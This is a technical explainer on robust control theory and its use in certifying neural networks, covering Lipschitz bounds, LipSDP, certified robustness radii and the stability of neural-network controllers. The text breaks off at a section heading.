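# Robust control ideas applied to neural networks and language models

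## What does robust control promise, and under what conditions?

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with feedback systems whose mathematical models are imperfect. Engineers try to prove, before a system runs, that it will keep working even if the model is somewhat wrong and outside influences disturb the system. They developed their methods for machines such as amplifiers, aircraft and disk drives, and researchers have since applied many of them to neural networks and, more recently, to language models. "Control" here means steering a process by measuring and correcting it. AI safety researchers also use the word for supervising AI systems they do not trust, which is a different subject.

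*Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) traces the theory to the electronic feedback amplifier that H.S. Black developed in 1927 and the design tools that H. Nyquist and H.W. Bode developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1930s and 1940s. Those tools applied to linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, G. Zames, I.W. Sandberg and V.M. Popov extended the approach to nonlinear systems, which include neural networks. The name "robust control" came into use in the 1980s, when engineers began to include the model's error in the design problem.

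### A feedback loop and its state

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, fixes its future behaviour. For a pendulum these are its angle and its speed. A system with a single number as its state is enough to show most of the theory:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, for instance the distance of a temperature from its target. A controller chooses the input u. The disturbance w comes from outside, and the designer cannot choose it. Engineers call the system under control the plant. With no input or disturbance, this plant's state grows by 20% per step, so a deviation of 1 becomes about 6.2 after ten steps.

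Feedback means that the controller computes u from the measured state. Take u = −0.7x. Substituting it gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), and a deviation now halves at every step. The number 0.5 is the closed-loop multiplier. If w is a constant 0.1, the state settles where x = 0.5x + 0.1, at an offset of 0.2. (Integral action, a control term that accumulates past errors, would remove the offset.)

Roughly, a system is stable if deviations die away without disturbances and bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. For the scalar loop, this requires a multiplier between −1 and 1. For a linear system with many state variables, the eigenvalues of its state matrix take the place of the multiplier. Scherer, in *Theory of Robust Control*, shows that several notions of stability coincide for linear systems with fixed coefficients, given mild conditions on how the state connects to the inputs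 and outputs: the eigenvalue test, bounded outputs for bounded inputs, and finite output energy for finite input energy. He also warns that this agreement is special to such systems and can fail for nonlinear ones. Anyone who claims that a neural network is stable therefore has to specify which notion they mean.

The usual tool for nonlinear systems is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. The decrease in V proves that the state approaches the target, so the designer does not have to solve for the trajectory. In the example, V(x) = x² works because, without disturbance, V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. The same function can also prove stability when the designer does not fully know the system. Suppose the real plant contains an extra nonlinear term f(x) whose shape is unknown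 but whose size never exceeds 0.4|x|. Then |x(t+1)| is at most 0.9|x(t)|, so V falls by at least 19% per step for every such f. Finding V is difficult for a large system, and a failed search does not prove instability.

### Gain

Stability is a yes-or-no property, and gain quantifies it as the largest factor by which a system can amplify the size of a signal. Size is usually measured as the square root of the signal's energy, which is the sum of its squared values over time (or the integral, in continuous time).

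When a stable linear system receives a sinusoidal input, its output settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, scaled by a factor that depends on the frequency. Scherer explains that the energy gain equals the largest of these factors over all frequencies, which control engineers call the H-infinity norm. With several inputs and outputs, the factor at each frequency is the largest singular value of a matrix, meaning the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

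In the scalar loop, the factor from w to x at frequency ω is 1/|e^(iω) − 0.5|. It is largest, at 2, for a constant disturbance and smallest, at about 0.67, for a disturbance that flips sign at every step. The gain from w to x is therefore 2, which matches the offset of 0.2 that a disturbance of 0.1 leaves. An engineer who cares about peaks rather than energy can define a peak-to-peak gain in the same way. It is also 2 here, but the two gains generally differ, so a bound on one can't be used as a bound on the other.

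Gain and Lyapunov arguments are connected. Teel and colleagues note that a system has finite gain from input to output if its undisturbed trajectories decay exponentially and its equations have bounded slopes.

### Model error and stability margins

So far the coefficient 1.2 has counted as exact, but in practice it belongs to a nominal model, the knowingly approximate description from which the analysis starts. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) compares the measured responses of many hard disk drives with the simple model engineers use to design their controllers. The model and measurements agree for slow signals, up to 2–3 radians per second on a normalised scale, but diverge in both size and timing for faster ones.

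The oldest way to allow for such error is to calculate how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. The gain margin gives the range of factors by which the loop's amplification can change without causing instability. In the example, if the controller gain becomes 0.7(1+δ), the multiplier becomes 0.5 − 0.7δ. The loop is stable while the multiplier stays between −1 and 1, so the controller gain can fall by up to about 71% or rise by up to about 214%.

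The phase margin is the largest shift in timing, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at any frequency. It matters mainly because delays cause such shifts. In the example, the margin is about 56 degrees, at a frequency where each step of delay shifts the timing by about 36 degrees. The loop therefore stays stable with one step of measurement delay, but with two steps the state oscillates and grows by about 6% per step.

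These classical margins vary one thing at a time, and real errors do not. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees, which also tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1, but which a small combined change of gain and phase can destabilise. They add that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. (Disk margins, their remedy, measure tolerance to both at once.)

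Robust control replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, a specified collection of systems that the designer considers possible. In the example, this could be every plant coefficient between 1.0 and 1.4. A more general way to define the set is to include every system of the form G(1 + WΔ), where G is the nominal model, Δ is any stable system with gain below 1, and the weight W sets how large the relative error may be at each frequency. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe the resulting controllers as guaranteed to work for every member of the set. They also note a drawback, which is that the design guards against impossible cases if some members could never occur. This is one source of conservatism, the amount by which a proved bound is worse than the true worst case.

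Scherer's example of a satellite with a flexible structure shows how a guarantee over a set differs from a series of tests. The satellite's damping coefficient is uncertain, between half and double its nominal value. Scherer encloses this range in a set of the form above and finds that the controller fails for some member. He then shrinks the permitted error and simulates a sample of members, and every sampled response looks stable. The exact test still fails because the relevant gain is about 1.09 and must not exceed 1, so the set contains a destabilising member that the sample missed. The permitted error would have to shrink by roughly another 8% for the guarantee to hold. Since the set contains many systems besides satellites with altered damping, the destabilising member may not be a satellite that anyone would build. We should probably read the failed test as a missing guarantee for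 this set, not as a prediction that the real satellite will be unstable.

### The small-gain theorem

The central tool for such proofs is the small-gain theorem. When two stable systems are connected in a loop, so that the output of each feeds the other, the loop is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

The proof is short. Let the gains be γ₁ and γ₂, let d be an outside signal entering the first system, and measure energies up to some finite time so that every quantity is finite. The input to the first system is d plus the output of the second, whose energy is at most γ₂ times that of the first system's output y. Hence ‖y‖ ≤ γ₁(‖d‖ + γ₂‖y‖). If γ₁γ₂ < 1, rearranging gives

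‖y‖ ≤ γ₁‖d‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

and since the right-hand side does not depend on the chosen time, the bound holds for good. Linearity plays no part in the argument. Dahleh and colleagues set the nonlinear case as an exercise and remark that the same proof holds in discrete and in continuous time.

Gains of 0.8 and 1.2 pass the small-gain test because their product, 0.96, is below 1. Gains of 0.8 and 1.3 have a product of 1.04, so the theorem doesn't apply and the loop may or may not be stable. For example, suppose the first system is y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.4v(t), whose gain is 0.8, and the second multiplies its input by a constant c. Each step then multiplies y by 0.5 + 0.4c. With c = 1.3 this multiplier is 1.02, and the loop diverges. With c = −1.3 it is −0.02, and any deviation vanishes almost at once. The two loops have the same gains because gain ignores sign and timing, and they behave differently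 only because c has a different sign. With c = ±1.2 the multiplier is 0.98 or 0.02, so the loop is stable in both cases, as the theorem guarantees.

The condition is thus sufficient but not necessary. Teel and colleagues note more generally that a feedback loop can be stable even when its parts are not, and unstable even when both parts are stable. In the running example, the loop is stable but the plant is not. Because the unstable plant has no finite gain, the theorem cannot apply directly to the plant and controller.

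Engineers avoid this by closing the nominal loop first and treating the model error as the second system. In the example, the nominal loop has gain 2 from w to x. A relative error δ in the controller adds −0.7δx where w enters, so its gain is 0.7|δ|. The product of the two gains is 1.4|δ|, which is below 1 for |δ| < 0.71. This bound matches the lower limit of the gain margin exactly but misses most of the upper range, where the true limit is 214%. But it also covers errors that vary over time, depend nonlinearly on x or have memory, not just a constant one, provided the error's gain stays within the limit.

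The small-gain condition can be far too strict for one known pair of systems but exact for a whole set. Dahleh and colleagues prove that a stable linear system M stays stable in a loop with every stable linear error Δ of gain at most 1 if and only if the gain of M is below 1. When M violates the condition, they construct a Δ that destabilises the loop. Khong and van der Schaft (2017) extend this necessity result to certain time-varying systems in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*. The condition can again be too strict when the designer knows more about the error than its size. For example, the designer may know that two separate errors enter at different points, or that the phase of the error stays within 30 degrees of zero. Dahleh and colleagues call the plain small-gain test conservative in both cases, because this knowledge may rule out the destabilising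 Δ.

### Rejecting disturbances against tolerating model error

A designer wants the loop to suppress disturbances and to tolerate errors in the model, but the first aim favors a high controller gain and the second a low one. The loop gain L is the combined amplification of the plant and controller at a given frequency. Dahleh and colleagues define the sensitivity S = 1/(1+L) as the factor by which a disturbance added to the plant's output reaches the output of the closed loop. Its complement, T = L/(1+L), is the corresponding factor for measurement noise. A large L makes S small, which suppresses disturbances.

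The effect of model error on stability depends on the complementary sensitivity T. In *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, Johansson applies the small-gain theorem to a relative model error Δ and shows that the closed loop is stable if the gain of TΔ is below 1. To meet this condition, T must be small at frequencies where the model may be badly wrong, which requires a small loop gain L. Since the sensitivity S satisfies S + T = 1 at every frequency, S and T cannot both be small at the same frequency.

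According to Scherer, a controller meets both demands over the whole set exactly when |W_p S| + |W T| ≤ 1 at every frequency, where W_p is how strongly the designer wants to suppress disturbances and W is how wrong the model may be. If both weights exceed 1 at some frequency, the left-hand side is larger than |S| + |T|, which is at least 1, so every controller fails the condition. This means that at a frequency where the model may be wrong by more than 100%, no linear controller of this kind can guarantee any suppression of disturbances across the set.

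The usual way out is to split the frequencies. Disturbances tend to be slow and models tend to be accurate for slow signals, so designers make L large there and let it fall off for fast signals. The running example shows the price of pushing further. Write the controller as u = −kx and vary k:

| Controller gain k | Closed-loop multiplier | Offset from a constant disturbance of 0.1 | Amplification of a disturbance that flips sign each step | Tolerated change in k | With one step of delay |
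|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −71% to +214% | stable |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | −83% to +83% | unstable |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.056 | 5.0 | −90% to +10% | unstable |

Raising k from 0.7 to 2.0 cuts the offset by more than two thirds, but it also makes the loop amplify fast disturbances fivefold and become unstable if the gain rises by more than another 10%. In the model, the controller with k = 1.2 removes any deviation in one step, but a single step of unmodelled delay destabilises it. The gain also can't be too low, because the plant is unstable by itself and feedback below k = 0.2 is too weak to stabilise it.

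Bode found a conservation law behind this pattern. Dahleh and colleagues give a version for continuous-time loops whose gain falls off fast enough with frequency. In these loops, the integral of ln|S| over all frequencies is a constant, which is zero if the open loop is stable and positive if it is not. Lowering sensitivity in one band therefore raises it in another, which engineers call the waterbed effect. A discrete-time counterpart holds in the example, where the average of ln|S| equals ln 1.2, about 0.18, for every k that stabilises the loop.

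### Neural networks in these terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which training sets by reducing the network's error on examples. The network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The numbers that pass from layer to layer are called activations.

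A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer first updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, a step called attention. It then passes each vector through a small network of the kind just described. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so the output becomes part of the next input, as in a feedback loop.

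An analyst can apply control theory to a neural network in several ways. They can treat the activations as the state and the layers as time steps, treat each token as a time step, or treat the whole network as one component in a feedback loop with a physical plant. In each case, they must decide what counts as the state, the disturbance and the gain.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee in robust control states that some quantity stays below a bound for every member of a set. A certificate is a checkable proof of such a statement, such as a Lyapunov function or a verified gain inequality. In the running example, one certified statement would be that, with u = −0.7x, the gain from w to x is at most 3.34 for every plant coefficient between 1.0 and 1.4. The worst case is a coefficient of 1.4, where the multiplier is 0.7 and the gain is 1/0.3. For a neural network, the set might be all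 inputs within a given distance of a particular image, and the quantity might be the change in the network's output.

The proof covers only systems in the set. Checking whether the real system belongs to the set requires measurements, a step Scherer describes as validating the uncertainty model. If the example plant's true coefficient is 1.8, the multiplier is 1.1 and the state diverges, even though the proof is correct.

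## How far can a small change in the input move a network's output?

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence, even when a person would not notice the difference. To rule such failures out, an engineer needs a limit on how much any small change can do. The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y

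where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. It is a gain in the sense of the previous section, except that it applies to the difference between two inputs instead of to a single signal.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Researchers therefore look for upper bounds. Any upper bound gives a valid guarantee, but the guarantee from a loose bound may be too weak to be useful.

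### Multiplying the gains of the layers

The simplest upper bound is the product of the gains of the network's parts. The gain of a weight matrix W is its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. The activation function relu(x) = max(x, 0) never increases the distance between two numbers. A relu network with weight matrices W₀, W₁ and so on therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W₀‖ × ‖W₁‖ × …, which is called the product-of-norms bound.

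Other activations contribute their own constants to the product. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1/4 for the sigmoid, correcting the value of 1 used in earlier papers, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

The product takes almost no time to compute. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) needed less than 0.1 seconds for each of 50 random networks with up to 50 layers. But the bound is often far too high, because the change that one layer stretches most may come out in a direction that the next layer barely stretches. The bound also uses very little of what we know about the activations. As Syed and Hu point out, it would hold for any activation that never increases distances, whereas relu, tanh and sigmoid also never fall when their input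 rises.

### Replacing each activation with a limit on its slope

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use this extra knowledge in a method called LipSDP. They first separate the part of the network that is easy to analyse from the part that is not. Take a network with one hidden layer:

v = W₀x + b₀, z = φ(v), f(x) = W₁z + b₁

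The map φ applies the activation function to each entry of the vector v to produce z. Every other step is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the constants cancel when we subtract, so Δv = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δz.

Only the step from Δv to Δz is nonlinear. A straight line between any two points on the graph of relu has a slope between 0 and 1, so the change Δzᵢ in neuron i's output always lies between 0 and the change Δvᵢ in its input. A single inequality expresses this:

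Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

Control engineers call this inequality a quadratic constraint and have long used such constraints for components that are hard to model exactly. LipSDP uses only the inequality to describe the activation. It therefore replaces one known function with an uncertainty set that contains every function whose slope stays between 0 and 1. Relu, tanh and sigmoid all belong to this set, so anything LipSDP proves for the set also holds for them.

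If the slope instead lies between α and β, the constraint becomes (Δzᵢ − αΔvᵢ)(βΔvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0. GELU needs this wider form because its slope runs from about −0.13 to 1.13.

The aim is now to prove that ‖W₁Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for the smallest possible ρ, since √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Give each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0. Every quadratic constraint is nonnegative, so their weighted sum is nonnegative too. Suppose we can find multipliers for which

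‖W₁Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Σ tᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

holds for all vectors Δx and Δz, including pairs that the network can never produce. For the pairs it does produce, the sum is nonnegative, so the first two terms together must be zero or less, as required.

Substituting Δv = W₀Δx turns the left-hand side into a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, and a semicolon separating the two rows of blocks, the condition is

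[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ] ⪯ 0

where "⪯ 0" means that the quadratic expression is never positive. This is the LipSDP matrix inequality. Both ρ and T enter it linearly, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. Solvers find its global minimum reliably, but the cost climbs steeply with the size of the matrix. A network with more layers leads to the same kind of inequality, with a larger matrix that has one row for every input and every hidden neuron.

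Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) note in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that a solution always exists. Setting T = ‖W₁‖²I and ρ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₀‖² works, and gives the product-of-norms bound. LipSDP searches over all permitted multipliers, so its bound is never worse than the product.

### A two-neuron example

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what each bound misses. Let

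f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x)

with two identical neurons whose outputs cancel. The output is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Here W₀ is a column with entries 1 and 1, and W₁ is a row with entries 1 and −1. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product of norms is 2.

For LipSDP, the two neurons can share one multiplier t because the problem is symmetric. Write d = Δz₁ − Δz₂ for the difference between the neurons' changes and s = Δz₁ + Δz₂ for their sum. The condition becomes

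(1 − t)d² − t(s − Δx)² + (t − ρ)Δx² ≤ 0

for all d, s and Δx. Setting s and Δx to zero shows that t must be at least 1, and setting d = 0 and s = Δx shows that ρ must be at least t. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1, and the LipSDP bound is 1.

LipSDP doesn't account for the cancellation because its inequality doesn't contain the constants b₀. Its bound must therefore also hold for relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which has the same weights. Between x = 0 and x = 1, only the first neuron of this network is active, and the output rises with slope 1, so no method that ignores the constants can prove a bound below 1.

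The product-of-norms bound also covers activations with negative slopes. If the absolute value function replaced relu, the same weights could give |x + 1| − |x − 1|, which has slope 2 between −1 and 1. Each bound in this example is therefore exact for the uncertainty set it assumes. The true constant is lower only because the actual network is less sensitive to its input than the worst case in either set.

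The most accurate variant of LipSDP in the 2019 paper relies on a false assumption. It tries to recover the lost information by using the fact that both neurons apply the same function. To do this, it links pairs of neurons and assumes that the difference between their responses also obeys the slope limit. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved this assumption in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with a network that behaves like a cosine. The network has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but the linked variant returns an arbitrarily small "bound" for it.

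The same error appears with the two-neuron weights. Linking the neurons pushes the bound towards 0, which is correct for relu(x) − relu(x) but wrong for relu(x) − relu(x − 1). As x goes from 0 to 1 in the second network, both neurons' inputs rise by 1, but one output rises by 1 and the other stays at 0, which the linking constraint rules out. A valid certificate needs a diagonal T, with a separate multiplier for each neuron.

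### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. The logit margin, m, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. For the decision to change, another class's score must rise by at least m relative to the chosen class's score.

The gap between two logits is the output vector multiplied by a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so an input change of size ε can alter the gap by at most √2Lε. The classification therefore cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

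m / (√2L)

This is the certified radius, which Fazlyab and colleagues derive from the geometry of the decision boundary. Using an upper bound instead of the true L gives a smaller radius that is still valid. If the bound is twice the true L, the radius is half as large.

With L = 10 and a margin of 5, the radius is about 0.35. This is a Euclidean distance over the whole image. For the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, changing every pixel by the same amount produces a total change 28 times as large. The certificate therefore allows every pixel to change at once by only about 0.013. (It also presupposes a sensible distance between inputs, which is much harder to define for text than for images.)

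A low Lipschitz constant L doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. Dividing all the logits by 100 divides both L and the margin by 100, so the certified radius doesn't change. Comparisons of L between networks are therefore incomplete unless they report margins.

### What the 2019 methods achieved

On MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers and test accuracy above 97%, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gave tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant than CPLip and SeqLip, the two competing methods they tested. CPLip's running time grows exponentially with the number of layers, and SeqLip relies on an approximation that can fall below the true value.

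They also concluded that the true Lipschitz constants were very close to a simple lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This conclusion is doubtful, because that number isn't always a lower bound for a relu network. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP can never return less than this number, because its slope constraint allows every activation to have slope 1 everywhere, in which case the network multiplies its input by all the matrices. The closeness of the LipSDP bounds to this number therefore suggests that they were nearly as good as the slope assumption permits, but it doesn't show how close they were to the constants of the real networks.

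Computing time limited the method to small networks. With one hidden layer, the program took 5.2 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. Using a single multiplier per layer cut the time for 3,000 neurons to 473 seconds but gave a looser bound.

The largest network in the study had 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, and computing its bound took about 12 minutes. However, the researchers split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds, so the result has the weakness of the product-of-norms bound at every cut. If the bound for each of the 100 pieces were only 10% too high, the final bound would be too high by a factor of nearly 14,000.

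Another approach from 2019, now mainly of historical interest, treated the layers themselves as dynamical systems. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, used Lyapunov theory to require that changes Δu in a layer's input and Δy in its output satisfy

ΔuᵀΔy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² > 0

With δ = 1 and ν = 0, this is essentially the ReLU constraint above, applied to a whole layer. During training, the requirement becomes a cap on each layer's spectral norm.

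Earlier versions of training with such caps, known as spectral-norm regularisation, imposed the same cap on every layer. Rahnama and colleagues added a way to choose the caps jointly, so that they can differ between layers. Roughly, the δ of one layer plus the ν of the next must exceed 1, so a tight cap on one layer can make up for a loose cap on its neighbour. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best setting raised a 50-layer network's accuracy under a simple one-step attack from 57% to 61% at the weakest attack strength and from 34% to 38% at the strongest.

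Their formal guarantee is less convincing. For one MNIST network and an input perturbation of size 0.1, their formula limits the output change to 0.138, but they measured an average change of 0.244. (Their table lists a limit of 0.435 because it uses the square root of the perturbation size.) The reasoning also has a gap, because a cap on the spectral norm ignores signs. A layer whose output falls whenever its input rises violates the requirement for any positive ν, however small its weights are. We should probably treat the accuracy gains as experimental results and not rely on the proof.

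### Reaching larger networks

Researchers have since tried to avoid solving LipSDP as one huge matrix inequality. Each layer of an ordinary network receives input only from the layer before it, so most entries of the LipSDP matrix are zero. Xue and colleagues used a theorem about matrices with this pattern, called chordal sparsity, to split the inequality into one small inequality for each pair of neighbouring layers without changing the minimum.

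For the largest networks tested, which had 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons, the split turns a matrix with 2,452 rows into 49 matrices with at most 100 rows each. The split version was clearly faster than plain LipSDP for networks deeper than about 20 layers. Below about 10 layers, the overhead of handling many small constraints could cancel the benefit. The paper also reports that the bounds tighten quickly when neurons are linked, but this result relies on the 2019 error. According to a later footnote, only the version without links gives a guaranteed bound in general.

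ECLipsE, a method from 2024, works through the network layer by layer. According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), it factors the single large constraint into smaller ones that connect from the input to the last hidden layer. A simplified version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite programming. It carries forward a matrix that summarises the earlier layers and calculates each layer's multiplier with a fixed formula. The result always satisfies the LipSDP inequality, so the bound is valid, but it is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

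Syed and Hu generalised the formula by adding an adjustable factor c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. For the two-neuron network, the bound is √(2/c), which is about 1.41 with ECLipsE-Fast and approaches LipSDP's value of 1 as c approaches 2. They also derived several other formulas, some of which replace singular values with sums that are easier to compute. Every formula gives a valid bound, so a user can compute them all and keep the lowest.

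The gains on real networks were modest. For MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, the best new bounds were 3% to 8% lower than those from ECLipsE-Fast, for example 17.32 instead of 18.79. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the best bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. No single setting was best for every network, and c = 1.3 improved the MNIST bounds but worsened those for the random networks. The largest networks tested had 100 layers of 160 neurons. Syed and Hu did not compute LipSDP's bounds, so we don't know how much looser the bounds from the fast formulas are.

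Some researchers train networks to have low bounds instead of analysing finished ones. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) compares its method, RS-LMI, with GloRo, which trains with the product of norms, and LipDiff, which rewrites LipSDP as a problem about eigenvalues. In the table, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, and the ImageNet network is ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers.

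| Data and method | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 77% | 35.5 | 5,520 s | 0.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, LipDiff | 80% | 14.8 | 2,777 s | 60 GB |
| CIFAR-10, RS-LMI | 83% | 13.6 | 1,102 s | 0.2 GB |
| ImageNet, GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 s | 5.3 GB |
| ImageNet, LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 s | 117 GB |
| ImageNet, RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 s | 5.4 GB |

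RS-LMI was about 19 times faster than LipDiff on ImageNet and used about a twentieth of the memory. But each row describes a different trained network, so the figures don't show which method would give the tightest bound for the same network.

RS-LMI limits each layer separately and multiplies the results, so its certificate is a product of norms, and it is also not a faster way to solve LipSDP. A theorem in the paper equates this product with the LipSDP bound, but for the two-neuron network the product is 2 and the LipSDP bound is 1. The method also checks each layer's limit only on randomly selected directions, so the limit holds with high probability rather than certainty. Calculating the spectral norms after training would show whether the limits hold, with little computation.

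Training seems to affect the bound at least as much as the method of calculation. On MNIST, ul Abdeen and colleagues report a bound of 140.6 for a network with ordinary training and 9.8 for one they trained under a LipSDP-type constraint, with accuracies of 96.5% and 97.1%, respectively. Without the margins, we can't tell how much the smaller bound increases the certified radius.

The ImageNet bounds are too high to be of much practical use. With L = 65,464, certifying a perturbation of size 0.1 requires a logit margin of more than 9,000. Bounds this high are hard to avoid in deep networks because the bounds of successive blocks multiply. ResNet18 contains eight residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its inner layers. Luo and colleagues show that such a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of its inner layers. If each block's bound were 4, the eight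 blocks alone would give a bound of 65,536.

One alternative is to bound the Lipschitz constant only near a particular input. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has a global constant of 1 but is flat for x above 1. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that, for small enough neighbourhoods, algorithms can compute local constants efficiently to any accuracy. But the common technique of tracking the range of values each neuron can take becomes uninformative when the neighbourhood is large. Unlike a global bound, a local certificate also covers only the inputs someone has checked. The choice between local and global bounds is narrower for transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

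## When does a feedback loop stay stable if part of it is a neural network?

A Lipschitz bound covers only a single pass through a network. In a feedback loop, the network's output affects its next input, so even a network with a modest gain can destabilise the machine it controls.

Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1990s. Levin and Narendra studied in 1993 how neural networks could stabilise nonlinear systems. In 2002, Barabanov and Prokhorov used matrix inequalities to test whether a recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back to itself) settles at an equilibrium. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler point out in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) that such results also apply to a controller and the system it controls if the two are modelled as a single recurrent network. Newer methods likewise separate the activation functions from the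 rest of the loop, which leaves a linear system connected to a stack of simple nonlinear functions.

### A controller with one neuron

Suppose a single neuron controls the plant from the first section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u = −tanh(x). tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. Near the target, each step multiplies the deviation by about 0.2, so it shrinks quickly. Far from the target, the neuron can reduce the deviation by at most 1 per step, while the plant increases it by 0.2x. These effects balance at about x = 5.0, and beyond that the state diverges.

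The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system returns to its target. Here it runs from about −5.0 to 5.0. For most systems nobody can compute this region exactly, so engineers look for a smaller set that provably lies inside it, called a certified region of attraction.

A constraint like the one in LipSDP can't certify any region here, because it requires only that tanh(x) lie between 0 and x. A neuron that always outputs 0 also satisfies that constraint, and the plant is unstable with such a neuron.

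A tighter constraint holds if x stays within a known range. For |x| ≤ r, tanh(x) lies between αx and x, where α = tanh(r)/r. With r = 3, α is about 0.33, so the multiplier never exceeds 0.87. Every state within 3 of the target then moves closer to it, so it stays in the range where the constraint is valid. The argument works until r reaches about 5.0, where α falls to 0.2, so in this case it recovers the whole region of attraction.

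### The general method

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extend this argument to linear plants with many state variables and controllers with many neurons. They first choose a range for the input of each neuron in the first layer, centred on its value at the target. The range of each neuron's input determines the range of its output, and the output ranges of one layer determine the input ranges of the next. Repeating this layer by layer gives every neuron its own slope limits αᵢ and βᵢ, and therefore its own quadratic constraint of the kind used in LipSDP. Here Δvᵢ and Δzᵢ are the deviations of the neuron's input and output from their values at the target.

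The next step is to look for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where x* is the target and P is a positive definite matrix. Yin and colleagues require that, for some multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and a small ε > 0,

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + 2Σ λᵢ(Δzᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ −ε‖x(t) − x*‖²

The sum is nonnegative when the slope limits hold, so V must fall. The unknowns P and λᵢ enter linearly, as in LipSDP, so a semidefinite program can find them.

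The slope limits hold only while the neurons' inputs stay in their chosen ranges, so the program needs a second condition. The set where V(x) ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid around the target. If Wᵢ is the row of weights that feeds neuron i in the first layer, the largest deviation of that neuron's input inside the ellipsoid is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. Yin and colleagues require this value to be no larger than the half-width of the neuron's range. The slope limits then hold at every state inside the ellipsoid, so V falls and the next state is also inside. The same argument applies at each later step, so the state converges to the target from anywhere in the ellipsoid, which is the certified region.

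Narrow ranges give tight slope limits but confine the ellipsoid to a small part of the state space, while wide ranges leave more room but may make the slope limits too loose to prove stability. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a series of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

### Unmodelled dynamics

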